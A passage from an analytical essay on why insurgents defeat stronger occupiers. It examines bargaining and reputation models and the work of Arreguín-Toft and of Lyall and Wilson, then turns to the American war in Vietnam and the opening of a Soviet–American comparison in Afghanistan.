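A committed player will never concede, whatever the cost. If the occupier knows the insurgents are committed, k is zero and the occupier should stay only if b is greater than c. If b is zero, it leaves on the first day. Insurgents who know the occupier will never leave should also give up at once, however much they value independence, unless they gain something from resistance itself. If both sides are committed, the war ends only when one of them is destroyed or runs out of resources.

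Such a player can be rational. Levin describes one whose costs of continuing are negative, which in the stay condition means that b is greater than c. Other players may be stubborn, or pretend to be. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two people dividing a sum of money. Each might be an obstinate type who always demands the same share and refuses anything less. Ordinary bargainers imitate the obstinate ones, because showing any flexibility amounts to giving in. The weaker side concedes at the start with some probability. A side is weaker if it is more impatient, makes a larger demand, or is less likely to be obstinate.

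In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) tested this model in the laboratory and found that people did imitate obstinate types. Their subjects were not governments at war, but the earlier example shows why an occupier would have the same incentive. The occupier planned to fight for two years and then leave. Insurgents who knew this would have to last only slightly longer, and even those who had meant to give up would probably hold on, so the plan works only if the insurgents do not know about it.

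A side cannot gain a reputation for commitment through talk alone. Maynard Smith pointed out that if announcements could settle a contest, every contestant would announce that it would go on forever. But even a faint reputation for commitment can decide a contest if a side does have one. Gieczewski notes that if one side has a tiny chance of being committed and the other is known to have none, the second must surrender immediately. The second side is bound to give up eventually, so the first has every reason to wait, and the second only loses more by delaying. In the example, an occupier known to be uncommitted would leave at once even if there were only one chance in a million that the insurgents would never quit.

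*Reputational Spillovers* (2026) applies this logic to a player with two opponents. If the player concedes to one, it reveals that it is not committed and must then concede to the other at once. This is a formal version of the fear that one withdrawal will lead to another. France does not fit the result well, since it gave up Indochina in 1954 and then fought in Algeria for more than seven years. The result assumes that a committed player is committed in both disputes, but a government may be ready to leave one territory and determined to keep another.

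## How insurgents avoid defeat: strategy, sanctuary and outside help

Unequal stakes can decide a war only if the insurgents keep k, the yearly chance that resistance ends, low for long enough. If they lose all their fighters in the first month, they lose the war, however much they wanted to win it. Arreguín-Toft offers the best-known account of how insurgents keep k low.

### Direct and indirect strategies

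A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one aims to break the enemy's will. A weak side that defends directly puts an army in the field to hold its territory, and one that defends indirectly turns to guerrilla warfare. The strong side's direct strategy is an ordinary attack on the enemy's army. Its indirect strategy is what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly at the expense of civilians. He expects the outcome to depend on the pairing:

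| Strong side | Weak side | Approaches | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Same | Strong side |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Opposite | Weak side |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Opposite | Weak side |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Same | Strong side |

Two regular armies agree on what counts as losing, such as a shattered army or a captured capital, and the stronger one can usually inflict that defeat quickly. Barbarism works against guerrillas because they depend on civilians for food, recruits and information on where the enemy is, and an occupier that kills or interns those civilians cuts off all three.

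In the opposite-approach pairings, the strong side has plenty of power but no decisive target. An army trained for battle cannot find guerrillas who avoid battle, and when it kills bystanders during the search, more people join the guerrillas. Bombing the cities of a country that defends itself with a regular army tends to harden its people's resolve, as German bombing did in London. Both kinds of war drag on, though the strong side's government has usually promised a quick end. The government must then escalate or look incompetent, and the opposition at home that Mack described has time to grow.

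Guerrillas need sanctuary, such as mountains, swamps, forest, or a border area that the enemy cannot or dare not enter. They also need a population willing to hide and supply them. Even with both, guerrilla warfare demands sacrifice, because fighters who will not defend a town leave their own farms and families in the enemy's hands. In 1870 the French had the terrain and the people for a guerrilla war against the invading Prussians and considered fighting one, but they surrendered when the Prussians threatened Paris.

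### Cutting down the forest

Arreguín-Toft's example of an occupier destroying a sanctuary is the Murid War, which the Russian Empire fought from 1830 to 1859 to conquer the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus Mountains. The Russians had to cross the thick beech forests of Chechnya, where marksmen attacked their columns and disappeared before the soldiers could respond. The Russians lost many men and struggled to supply the rest. Only heavy artillery could break the mountain fortresses beyond the forests.

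The Russians eventually cut down thousands of trees, leaving Chechnya with hardly any forest. By 1859 they could bring up their heavy guns and reduce the strongholds to rubble, and resistance soon collapsed.

This is good evidence that sanctuary matters, but it does not fit the theory well. Arreguín-Toft counts deliberate deforestation as barbarism because it violates the laws of war, though the conventions he cites date from 1899 or later. Barbarism is supposed to be an indirect strategy, but felling trees to bring up artillery directly attacks the enemy's capacity to fight. He more or less concedes this when he writes that barbarism defeats guerrillas by destroying their capacity.

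The war also lasted 29 years, although he expects same-approach wars to be short. It probably counts as one because, when strategies changed during a war, he classified it by its final phase. According to a footnote, conciliation, such as bribes, amnesties and political reforms, helped end the war. The axes and guns may therefore not have won it alone, and Russia would not have won if it had withdrawn after ten years.

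### The test

To test the theory, Arreguín-Toft classified both sides' strategies in about 170 wars fought between 1800 and 1998. The strong side won 76 per cent of the same-approach wars, and the weak side won 63 per cent of the opposite-approach wars. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years against 2.69. Weak sides that received no outside support were still three times as likely to win with an opposite approach as with the same one.

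The weak side won 14 of the 22 opposite-approach wars. That is a small sample for a general theory, but the difference is still hard to dismiss.

His explanation for the rising number of weak-side victories is less successful. He argues that after the Second World War the industrial powers built mechanised armies for a war in Europe, while insurgents elsewhere copied Mao's long guerrilla campaign in China. Armies cannot easily replace their tanks and training, so the two approaches met more often. The share of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches did rise, from 5.9 per cent in 1800–1849 to 22.2 per cent after 1950.

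That rise is much too small to explain the trend. If the weak side wins 63 per cent of wars in which the two sides use opposite approaches and 24 per cent of the rest, it should have won about 33 per cent of all wars after 1950 (0.222 × 63 + 0.778 × 24). It actually won 51 per cent. The same calculation gives 26 per cent for 1800–1849, when the weak side won 12 per cent. The change in strategy would therefore account for a rise of only 6 or 7 points, out of an actual rise of 39.

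Part of the rest came from same-approach wars, which, as Schu pointed out, the weak side also began to win more often. The weak side's record in opposite-approach wars improved too, from 7 wins in 14 before 1950 to 7 in 8 afterwards, according to the list of wars printed with the article.

### Problems with the coding

Arreguín-Toft names six movements that followed Mao's model: the Algerian rebels, the Vietminh, the Cuban insurgents, the Malayan communists, the Hukbalahap in the Philippines and, to a large extent, the Afghan mujahideen who fought the Soviet Union. Of their wars, his own list classifies only the Cuban one as opposite-approach. It classifies the American war in Vietnam as same-approach, although he says in a footnote that he coded it as opposite-approach.

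These entries mostly count against his theory. He may have classified Algeria as same-approach because the French tortured prisoners and interned civilians, but the theory then predicts a French victory. Moving Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan to the opposite-approach group would raise the weak side's wins in that group from 14 of 22 to 17 of 25. The theory may well be sounder than his test of it, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

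"Barbarism" is the weakest category. It includes massacre, torture, concentration camps, chemical weapons, felling forests and bombing cities. Some of these acts terrify people, while others cut guerrillas off from food and cover, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same result from both. A bombing campaign not aimed at civilians counts as barbarism if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after its own damage reports cast serious doubt on whether the bombing was working. A campaign that worked would not meet that test, so part of the link between barbarism and failure is built into the definition.

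Each side also chooses its strategy based on how it expects the war to turn out. Insurgents with mountains to retreat to and allies across the border can choose guerrilla warfare, which is often impossible on an open plain. If guerrillas do better, the reason may be the terrain and the allies rather than the strategy. *Rage Against the Machines*, by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, makes the related criticism that Arreguín-Toft's test compares percentages without allowing for terrain, type of government or the size of the power gap, and mixes guerrilla wars with conventional ones.

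### Armies that cannot find the enemy

Lyall and Wilson avoided this mixture by studying only wars in which the rebels fought as guerrillas. They collected 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won 81 per cent of their wars before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. Other states' win rate fell similarly, from 80 to 33 per cent. Because the rebels used guerrilla warfare throughout the period, the spread of guerrilla methods cannot explain this fall.

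They argue that armies lost touch with the people around them. Before the First World War, soldiers got most of their food, water and fodder from local people, usually by force. They were often brutal, but they had to learn the district's languages and quarrels, and so could work out whom to reward or punish. A mechanised army gets its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and needs many of its men to run and repair its vehicles, so it has trouble telling insurgents from their neighbours. When it punishes the innocent as often as the guilty, joining the insurgents starts to look safer.

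To test this, Lyall and Wilson counted the soldiers per armoured vehicle in each army in the year before the war, and allowed for foreign support, national power, type of government and several other factors. Between 1918 and 2005, the most mechanised armies were about 50 per cent less likely to win than the least mechanised, though the uncertainty range is wide (7 to 89 per cent). The result also held among wars of the same decade, so it does not seem to reflect some other change over time.

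After 1945, states won 4 of the 32 wars in which they used more than 25 helicopters, and 41 of the other 103. This simpler comparison looks more dramatic than the vehicle count but is weaker evidence, because generals probably send helicopters to wars that are already going badly.

These figures don't measure information, which Lyall and Wilson studied by comparing two American divisions in neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had about ten soldiers per vehicle, and the 101st Air Assault Division had nearly 68. The 101st ran 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot and some with Iraqi forces. The 35,000-strong task force that included the 4th averaged 169 a day, mostly in vehicles. One soldier from the 101st said that nobody could make eye contact with locals from a vehicle moving at 20 or 30 miles an hour.

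The 101st did better than the 4th, although it was responsible for 6.4 million Iraqis and the 4th for 3.4 million. But the 4th's area included Saddam Hussein's home town and part of the fault line between Sunni and Shia Muslims. The divisions' commanders also had different ideas. Lyall and Wilson, one of whom had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans, drew on interviews with only 25 soldiers and marines and call the comparison suggestive.

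A later study, Mehrl's *Rage and the Machines* (2023), used new data for 1989 to 2016 and found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed. If mechanised armies strike blindly, they might be expected to kill more, but armoured vehicles also make an army better at fighting, which may offset the effect by reducing civilian deaths. Van Wie suggests that the right mix of armour and foot patrols depends on how strong the insurgents are locally. Armour would be most useful for clearing an area they hold, while foot patrols gather better information but expose soldiers to more danger.

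### Borders and foreign arms

Outside help can mean money and weapons, or a border to retreat across. A review of the research in Small Wars Journal distinguishes active support, which a foreign government gives on purpose, from passive support, in which a neighbour cannot keep the insurgents out. Passive support can protect a movement with no foreign backers if there is a border nearby.

In *Beating Goliath*, Record (2007) examined eleven wars from the American War of Independence onwards to find out why the weaker side won. He concluded that foreign help was the factor most consistently associated with insurgent success, though it never guaranteed success and usually worked alongside will and strategy. Because he studied wars that the weaker side won, his findings cannot show whether losing insurgents lacked such help.

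Lyall and Wilson included insurgents who lost and reached a similar result. They scored each insurgency 0, 1 or 2, with one point for foreign economic or military aid and one for a refuge in a neighbouring country. Between 1918 and 2005, a government facing insurgents with both was 87 per cent less likely to win than one facing insurgents with neither. The uncertainty range is 52 to 119 per cent, and since no probability can fall by more than 100 per cent, the exact figure is not very reliable. The direction of the link is more reliable, because they also found it in insurgencies before 1918. Some of the link may exist because foreign governments prefer to arm movements that look likely to win.

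That score cannot show whether the guns or the sanctuary mattered more. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study of 89 insurgencies for the US Marine Corps, treats sanctuary and foreign intervention as separate factors and also considers outside help for the government. Separating them is better because a government can sometimes seal a border without stopping the money, or the reverse. *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, by Byman, Chalk and colleagues, likewise found that some kinds of help allow a movement to survive a ferocious offensive or a loss of popularity, while others add little.

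There is less statistical evidence that sanctuary inside the country helps insurgents. Lyall and Wilson found no sign that rough terrain helped them, which seems to contradict the Murid War. But they measured roughness by average altitude, so a low-lying forest or swamp scores close to zero. Their result is evidence against the idea that mountains decide these wars, but it offers little evidence about forests such as the beech woods of Chechnya.

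Foreign support may also explain part of the trend that Arreguín-Toft's theory leaves unexplained. As empires broke up into independent states, there were more borders that a pursuing army could not legally cross. During the Cold War, the two superpowers were also willing to arm each other's enemies.

### Survival does not make an occupier leave

These findings help explain something Mack's argument did not: why some insurgents last long enough for opposition to build up in the occupier's country. Mack's argument is still needed, because delay alone does not give an occupier a reason to withdraw. Arreguín-Toft accepts this and presents his theory as an explanation of when Mack's political pressures take effect. He thinks they do so only when victory takes longer than expected.

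Lyall and Wilson provide the best evidence that survival is not the whole explanation. After allowing for mechanisation, foreign support and other factors, they found that foreign occupiers between 1918 and 2005 were 59 per cent less likely to win than governments fighting rebels at home. If sanctuary, weapons and information explained everything, it should not matter who was fighting the insurgents. Lyall and Wilson attribute the difference to nationalism, but it also fits unequal stakes, since an occupier, unlike a government at home, can leave. They found no such disadvantage before 1918, perhaps because early insurgents rarely survived long enough for the occupier's lower stake to matter, or because nationalism had not yet spread as widely.

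Foreign help is harder to reconcile with Mack's argument, because a movement with a rich patron and a sanctuary across the border can keep fighting after its own people have tired of the war. The patron's resolve may then matter more than the people's.

Resolve can also affect how well insurgents survive. Officers of the 101st noticed that Iraqis told them less and less as the division's tour neared its end. The informers expected the Americans they knew to leave and did not yet trust their replacements, so they broke off contact to protect themselves. An occupier that people expect to leave will struggle to find insurgents.

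## Vietnam: the search for a breaking point

The Geneva agreements of 1954 ended France's war in Indochina and left Vietnam with a communist government in the north and an anti-communist one in the south. The southern government, in Saigon, was an American client, dependent on American money and arms, and later on American troops. Its enemies were the Viet Cong, who were southern insurgents, and the regular army of North Vietnam, whose leaders in Hanoi wanted to unite the country. By early 1965 the communist forces seemed about to win. President Lyndon Johnson started bombing the North and sent combat troops to the South.

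In July 1965, McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, told him that they had all had "grave objections" to sending large ground forces to Vietnam (Wilson Quarterly, 1983). The administration sent the troops because it thought losing would be worse. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, found near-consensus at the time that keeping the communists out of the South was vital to the United States. David Halberstam, a reporter who later became a famous critic of the war, wrote in 1965 that Vietnam was perhaps one of only five or six countries truly vital to American interests. Few people in Washington saw the United States as having less at stake than its opponents.

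### The plan

The United States hoped to make the war so painful that Hanoi would stop fighting in the South. It did not intend to conquer North Vietnam. Since Hanoi could give up the South and still keep its own state, American officials thought it would eventually decide that the South was not worth the losses.

The bombing campaign against the North, Operation Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965. Johnson increased it in steps and sometimes paused it, to show Hanoi that worse would follow if it did not give way. This method drew partly on academic theorists such as Robert Osgood, who, according to *Vietnam and Limited War Theory*, saw limited war as a tool for bargaining with the enemy. But North Vietnam had little industry to lose, and most of its weapons came from the Soviet Union and China. In 1966 a panel of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that the bombing had not measurably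 affected Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. Johnson stopped the bombing altogether in November 1968.

On the ground, General William Westmoreland fought a war of attrition. His troops searched for enemy units and tried to kill men faster than Hanoi could replace them. An army fighting guerrillas can seldom measure its progress by the cities it captures, so, as *The War in Numbers* points out, the Americans' reliance on statistics was perhaps inevitable. The best known statistic was the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after each action.

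The plan had precedents. Communist guerrillas had given up in Greece, the Philippines and Malaya, and in Korea the communists had settled for roughly the old border after a long stalemate. Some officials also hoped the Soviet Union would tire of the expense and urge Hanoi to compromise. But at the end of 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, put the chance of success by early 1967 at fifty-fifty, although some of his colleagues were more confident. His estimate is closer to the earlier model, in which an occupier can sensibly start a war it has a good chance of losing, than to Mack's picture of a strong side that expects to win easily.

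### Counting the dead

Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, compared the strength of each side in 40 international wars with its willingness to suffer. Mueller reports Rosen's finding that a side that was stronger but less willing to suffer, as the United States was in Vietnam, still had a 60 per cent chance of winning. These odds are slightly better than those McNamara gave the Americans. They imply that a greater willingness to suffer helps the weaker side, but that it still does not usually win. The estimate is rough, because only some of the 40 wars can have set a stronger side against one more willing to suffer.

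Mueller estimated that the Vietnamese communists lost 500,000 to 600,000 soldiers in battle between 1965 and 1974, or 2.5 to 3 per cent of their side's pre-war population. To see how unusual this was, he compared it with figures that J. David Singer and Melvin Small had compiled for 100 international wars since 1816. Hardly any of the hundreds of countries that took part in those wars had lost even 2 per cent.

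| Country and war | Battle deaths as a share of prewar population |
|---|---|
| Paraguay, Chaco War (1932–35) | 5.6% |
| Germany, Second World War | 4.4% |
| Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4% |
| France, First World War | 3.3% |
| Bolivia, Chaco War | 3.2% |
| Vietnamese communists, 1965–74 | 2.5–3.0% |
| Germany, First World War | 2.7% |
| Japan, Second World War | 1.4% |
| United States, Second World War | 0.3% |

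The United States lost 46,498 men in battle in Vietnam, about 0.02 per cent of its population. As a share of population, the communists' losses were more than a hundred times larger. Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, had predicted that the Americans would kill ten of his men for each one they lost and would still tire first.

The number of communist deaths is doubtful. The official American total, 950,765, rested partly on the body count, which officers had strong reasons to exaggerate. They sometimes counted civilians or counted the same body twice. In a 1974 survey of army generals who had commanded in the war, 61 per cent said the count was often inflated and only 26 per cent called it reasonably accurate. The count also missed some of the dead, including bodies the communists hid and many of those killed by bombs and shells. A Pentagon office that checked the count against captured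 documents thought it was at least 30 per cent too high. Mueller cut it by rather more, partly because General Giap, the North Vietnamese commander, had agreed in 1969 that he had already lost half a million men.

Mueller may have lowered his estimate too much. In 1995 the Vietnamese government announced that 1.1 million of its fighters had died between 1954 and 1975, which is nearly double his figure, though it covers a longer period. The population he used to calculate the death rate is just as uncertain. He added about four million southerners to the North's 16 million people, assuming they sided with Hanoi. Dividing his estimate by the population of the whole country instead gives losses of between 1.7 and 2 per cent, which are still very high but less exceptional.

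More basically, a country's losses in a war don't show how many it would have accepted before giving up. Most of the countries in Singer and Small's data stopped losing men because they had won, or because an enemy army was about to overrun them. The United States lost 0.3 per cent in the Second World War, which was not its breaking point. The low figures for other wars therefore don't show that other peoples would have given up at 2 per cent. Mueller concedes part of this when he says that Japan surrendered in the face of invasion and occupation, not through attrition.

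The losses in Vietnam were also spread over ten years. Mueller estimated that the communists lost 50,000 to 60,000 men a year, while roughly 200,000 North Vietnamese reached military age each year. During the war, Pentagon analysts concluded that it was physically impossible to exhaust Hanoi's supply of men. The communists could also reduce their losses by avoiding battle, as they often did after 1968. Westmoreland's plan therefore depended on Hanoi deciding to stop fighting.

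### What Hanoi had at stake

Mueller could not see why the communists accepted such losses for a goal that was "far from central" to the survival of their state. The journal published two replies with his article. Richard Betts, of the Brookings Institution, answered that Hanoi regarded the South as part of its own country that it wanted back, not as foreign territory. Frederick Brown, of the State Department, argued that unification defined North Vietnam's purpose as a nation, and that its leaders saw the war as the latest stage of a struggle for independence that had begun against the Chinese two thousand years earlier.

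Mueller accepted that unification mattered enormously to Hanoi. But he insisted that North Vietnam could always have returned to the prewar situation and tried again later, while Japan in 1945 could only fight on or accept occupation. He also pointed out that the Vietnamese had put up with foreign rule for long periods.

Vietnam only partly fits Mack's argument, which infers the stakes from who can invade whom. His description of a total war fits the Viet Cong, who had foreign troops in their villages, better than it fits North Vietnam, which the United States bombed but never invaded. After the Viet Cong's heavy losses in 1968, the northern army did most of the large-scale fighting. So the side that outlasted the Americans was mainly a state that could have survived without fighting beyond its own border.

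Treating the size of the sacrifice as proof of the size of the stake, as Mueller comes close to doing, is the circular reasoning Kertzer warned about. The leaders' statements at the time are not much better evidence. Ho said in 1966 that he would fight for twenty years if the Americans wanted to, but Johnson had promised in 1965 that the United States would not grow tired.

Interviews with prisoners are more useful because researchers conducted them while the outcome was still uncertain. Konrad Kellen, who studied communist morale for the RAND Corporation, found that captured soldiers believed in their cause, were sure they could not lose and hated the United States. He also described self-criticism sessions in which the army tried to rid its men of the fear of death. This kind of resolve comes partly from what is at stake and partly from an organisation that is good at suppressing doubt.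 North Vietnam had no opposition party or free press through which families could question whether the fight for the South was worth losing more sons.

### American losses and American opinion

The United States went through most of the early steps in Mack's account. In July 1965 Johnson raised the monthly draft call from 17,000 men to 35,000. The number of American troops in Vietnam rose from about 184,000 at the end of that year to about 536,000 at the end of 1968, and annual American deaths rose from under 2,000 to nearly 17,000. In 1968 Congress added a temporary 10 per cent surcharge to income tax. Protest against the war and the draft grew with each increase.

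Gallup asked Americans in repeated polls whether their country had made a mistake in sending troops to fight in Vietnam. In August 1965, 24 per cent said yes. By October 1967, 47 per cent said yes and 44 per cent said no. The share who said yes reached 53 per cent in August 1968 and 61 per cent in May 1971.

Mueller thinks mounting casualties explain this decline. In *Reflections on the Vietnam Antiwar Movement* (1984), he recalls that support fell as American casualties rose, following the same mathematical relation in Vietnam as in Korea. Vietnam became the less popular war only after its casualties had far exceeded Korea's. In his 1973 book, he calculated that each tenfold increase in casualties went with a drop in support of about 15 percentage points. An increase from 1,000 casualties to 10,000 therefore reduced support as much as one from 10,000 to 100,000. In RAND's *Casualties, Public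 Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War*, Lorell and Kelley also found a strong inverse relationship between casualties and support in both wars.

In *Success Matters* (2006), Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler instead used surveys from the Iraq War to argue that people will tolerate casualties if they think the war is right and, above all, if they expect it to succeed. On this view, a government loses support when the public stops expecting victory, and casualties reduce support most when they seem to be achieving nothing.

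The polls on Vietnam cannot settle whether support for the war fell because casualties accumulated or because people lost hope of victory. A running total of casualties can only rise, so it will correlate with almost anything that falls steadily, including hope. The polls are evidence against the idea that people responded mainly to the latest losses, because support kept falling after 1968 even though far fewer Americans were dying each year. That later decline fits either of the other explanations, since the total was still rising and the government had stopped promising to win.

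In the stay condition, past deaths are a sunk cost, so a public that looks only ahead should care about next year's losses and k, the chance that the resistance ends. If Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler are right, insurgents gain most by showing that they are undefeated, whereas Mueller's theory implies that they gain by killing more soldiers, even when they lose the battle.

Americans who called the war a mistake did not necessarily want to leave. Many of the Democrats who voted against Johnson in the New Hampshire primary of March 1968 thought he was not fighting hard enough. The people most exposed to the war were also not the first to turn against it. Mueller found that the young and the well educated supported it most strongly, which does not fit the simple explanation that conscription turns conscripts against a war.

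### Tet and the refusal of more troops

At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam. They hoped to bring down the government and start a general uprising, but neither happened. They lost perhaps 30,000 men, and the Viet Cong never fully recovered. But the attack shocked Americans, because Westmoreland and others had spent the previous autumn reporting progress.

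Support for the war had been falling before Tet, and more Americans already thought the war a mistake than did not. Tet had a greater effect on policy. The generals asked for about 200,000 more men, and Mack notes that the government refused such a request for the first time, even though the military situation had worsened. On 31 March Johnson restricted the bombing and announced that he would not run for re-election. According to Betts, the government authorised no further increase in troops after that month.

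This is the best evidence for Mack's claim that political limits tighten as a war grows. But opposition from below was only part of the reason. Clark Clifford, who had just replaced McNamara and had supported the war until then, asked the military how many more men it would need and how long victory would take. Nobody could tell him, and he turned against escalation. His change of mind does not fit Mack's claim that leaders concede only because they have no choice.

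### The way out, 1969–75

Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, gradually withdrew American troops and handed the fighting to the South Vietnamese, a policy known as Vietnamisation. By the end of 1971 about 157,000 remained. The draft took fewer men each year and ended in 1973.

In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded South Vietnam with 14 divisions and 200 tanks. Nixon resumed heavy bombing of the North and mined its main harbour. The South Vietnamese army stopped the offensive after months of fighting but could not drive the invaders out completely. The communists lost between 50,000 and 100,000 lives. Betts argues that both sides had "bending points" as well as breaking points, meaning that they could put off their aims without giving them up, as Hanoi did by waiting and Washington did by passing the war to Saigon.

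Voters did not insist on leaving Vietnam regardless of the consequences. Salon's *How Richard Nixon reinvented American warfare* (2014) describes how Nixon's opponents in the 1972 election tried to make an issue of the 20,000 Americans who had died in the war since he took office. Their candidate, George McGovern, ran openly against the war and lost 49 of the 50 states to Nixon. By then, few Americans were still fighting on the ground.

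After another round of bombing in December, the parties signed an agreement in Paris in January 1973. The last American troops went home, but North Vietnamese units stayed in the South. Nixon secretly promised South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that the United States would retaliate if Hanoi broke the agreement. Later that year Congress banned American military action in Indochina, which made the promise worthless, and in 1974 it cut aid to Saigon.

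North Vietnam attacked again in March 1975, with a conventional army. Thieu ordered a retreat to a shorter line, which turned into a rout, and Saigon fell on 30 April. The speed of the collapse apparently surprised even North Vietnam's leaders. Political attrition had led the United States to withdraw its troops two years earlier, but tanks and infantry divisions defeated South Vietnam.

### A victory thrown away?

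Lewis Sorley, a former army officer, argues in *A Better War* (1999) that the United States and South Vietnam had won by late 1970 and that Congress then threw the victory away. He largely credits General Creighton Abrams, who replaced Westmoreland in 1968 and concentrated on protecting the population instead of hunting enemy units. Sir Robert Thompson, a British expert on counter-insurgency, claimed that the bombing of December 1972 had won the war because Hanoi would have accepted any terms.

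Sorley is right that conditions had improved. Betts says it is only a slight exaggeration to claim that the United States and Saigon won the war against the guerrillas between 1968 and 1973. More villages were beyond the Viet Cong's reach, and the roads were safer. But Betts calls the victory hollow because the Saigon government did not fill the space the Viet Cong had left, and because the northern army was saving its strength until the Americans had gone.

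Thompson's case is weaker. He inferred from Hanoi's shortage of anti-aircraft missiles and the mining of its harbour that it was beaten. An American admiral who agreed with him also relied on a prisoner's memory of how pale his guards looked during the raids. Mueller replies that the Americans had increased the suffering several times before and that the North had adapted each time. When American aircraft finally destroyed an important bridge in May 1972, the North Vietnamese had a bypass 200 yards away and the bridge working again by July.

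Even if Sorley is right about 1970, his argument does not contradict Mack's. A victory that lasts only while American aircraft and money keep arriving requires the American public to keep paying for it. Congress refused to do so, roughly as Mack would have predicted.

### Strategy and the Saigon government

Critics who blame American strategy tend to recommend opposite remedies. Some say the army should have protected villages from the start, while others say civilian theories of gradual pressure stopped it from hitting the North hard enough. In *Great Power Failure in the 'Hot Wars' of the Cold War* (2019), Euan Findlater combines the two views. He blames limited-war theory for weakening the use of force and the army's reliance on firepower for alienating the people it was supposed to win over. Arreguín-Toft's mismatch between direct attack and guerrilla warfare would explain the second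 failure, at least before 1968.

Abrams's change of method is a partial test. It produced better results in the countryside, but public support for the war did not recover, perhaps because most Americans had already made up their minds. A harsher war might not have worked either. Leslie Gelb and Betts listed, with some irony, what might have been enough: nuclear weapons, a million men, the removal of every sanctuary, a nearly perfect programme for securing the villages and real political reform in Saigon. Mueller adds that invading the North could have brought in China, or drawn the United States into the kind of guerrilla war the French had lost. The strategist Bernard Brodie, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Vietnam Not Winnable*, judged that by early 1968 even the best possible outcome could not have justified what it would take to achieve it.

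The weakness of the Saigon government explains more. Saigon had as much at stake as Hanoi, as Betts acknowledges, so neither unequal stakes nor unwillingness to suffer can explain why only Saigon collapsed. South Vietnam lost 220,357 soldiers in battle between 1965 and 1974. Excluding the about four million southerners whom Mueller counts on Hanoi's side, that was 2.2 per cent of the remaining ten million, not far below the share the communists lost. But the Americans had built the South Vietnamese army to fight as they did, with lavish firepower and supplies, and it began to run short of ammunition and spare parts when aid fell. It also had poor leaders, who ordered the disastrous retreat of 1975.

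A client's weakness also affects its patron's resolve. If Saigon could never stand alone, each year of American effort brought the end of the war no closer, and k stayed low whatever happened on the battlefield. Betts thinks Congress finally rebelled partly because years of effort had been wasted on an inept client.

### How much of Mack's chain holds

The record supports the middle of Mack's argument best. Casualties and spending rose, opposition grew, and the government refused its generals more men while it still had plenty to send. The record supports the later steps less well. Nixon could not realistically have sent another half million troops, but he kept the war going for four years, chose the pace of withdrawal and won re-election by a landslide. Public opinion narrowed his choices but did not determine the date or terms of the American exit.

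The first step in the argument, that the United States had less at stake, needs the most revision. In 1965 Johnson and his advisers believed that a great deal depended on Vietnam, partly because of the domino theory, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Misadventure Revisited* notes that Johnson never suggested defeat would be acceptable. Mueller argues that Vietnam began to matter less to the United States soon after the troops arrived, for reasons that had little to do with the fighting. In late 1965 the Indonesian army began to destroy that country's communist party, and China soon turned inward during the Cultural Revolution, so a communist victory in Vietnam no longer seemed likely to spread communism across the region. This fits the weaker version of Mack's claim, that the occupier's stake may be large at first but is less durable than that of the people it fights.

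## Afghanistan: a dictatorship and a democracy both withdraw

In 1973 Congress banned further American military action in Indochina, and its members answered to voters who were tired of the war. A government that censors its newspapers and never faces a real election might be able to stay in a small war for as long as it liked. Afghanistan allows a rough test. The Soviet Union fought there from 1979 to 1989 and the United States from 2001 to 2021. Each had about 100,000 soldiers in the country at the peak, supported a client government in Kabul, fought insurgents who could retreat into Pakistan, and withdrew with its army intact.

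The two wars differed in other ways. The Soviet Union shared a long border with Afghanistan, and the United States armed the insurgents. When the Americans later fought there, they were far from home, and no great power backed their enemies on that scale. Still, the Soviet withdrawal is evidence against the claim that only voters can make an occupier leave.

### Why the Soviet Union went in

Afghan communists seized power in a coup in April 1978. Their land reforms and mass arrests provoked revolts, and in March 1979 soldiers in the western city of Herat joined an uprising there. The Afghan leader, Nur Muhammad Taraki, asked Moscow for troops. According to minutes that emerged after the Soviet Union broke up, Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, at first told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that they must not lose Afghanistan under any circumstances. Within a day or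 so he and Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, turned against sending the army. Andropov said that only Soviet bayonets would keep the Afghan government in power, and Gromyko feared damaging the Soviet Union's improving relations with the West. Taraki suggested sending soldiers from Soviet Central Asia in Afghan uniforms, but the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, put him off.

The leadership changed its mind after Taraki's deputy, Hafizullah Amin, overthrew him in September and had him killed. Amin's brutality was spreading the revolt, and the KGB suspected him of turning towards the United States. Andropov, Gromyko and the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, won over the ailing Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, although the chief of the general staff objected. According to Findlater, the Politburo's commission on Afghanistan deliberately shut out dissenting opinions. A dictatorship may therefore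 find it easier than a democracy to start such a war.

Soviet troops killed Amin in December 1979 and installed Babrak Karmal in his place. According to Cassidy (2003), in *Russia in Afghanistan and Chechnya*, the Soviets wanted a stable government friendly to Moscow and an end to the insurrection. Soviet leaders expected to guard the cities and main roads for a short time while the Afghan army did most of the fighting, but much of that army deserted.

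Cassidy puts the Soviet dead at close to 14,000, about 0.005 per cent of the Soviet population and far below the American rate in Vietnam. Estimates of Afghan deaths range from about half a million to two million. Even the lowest estimate would be about one Afghan in thirty, and more than five million others fled the country. Most of the Afghan dead were civilians, so these figures are better evidence of how much Afghans suffered than of how much they were willing to sacrifice.

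### Gorbachev's time limit

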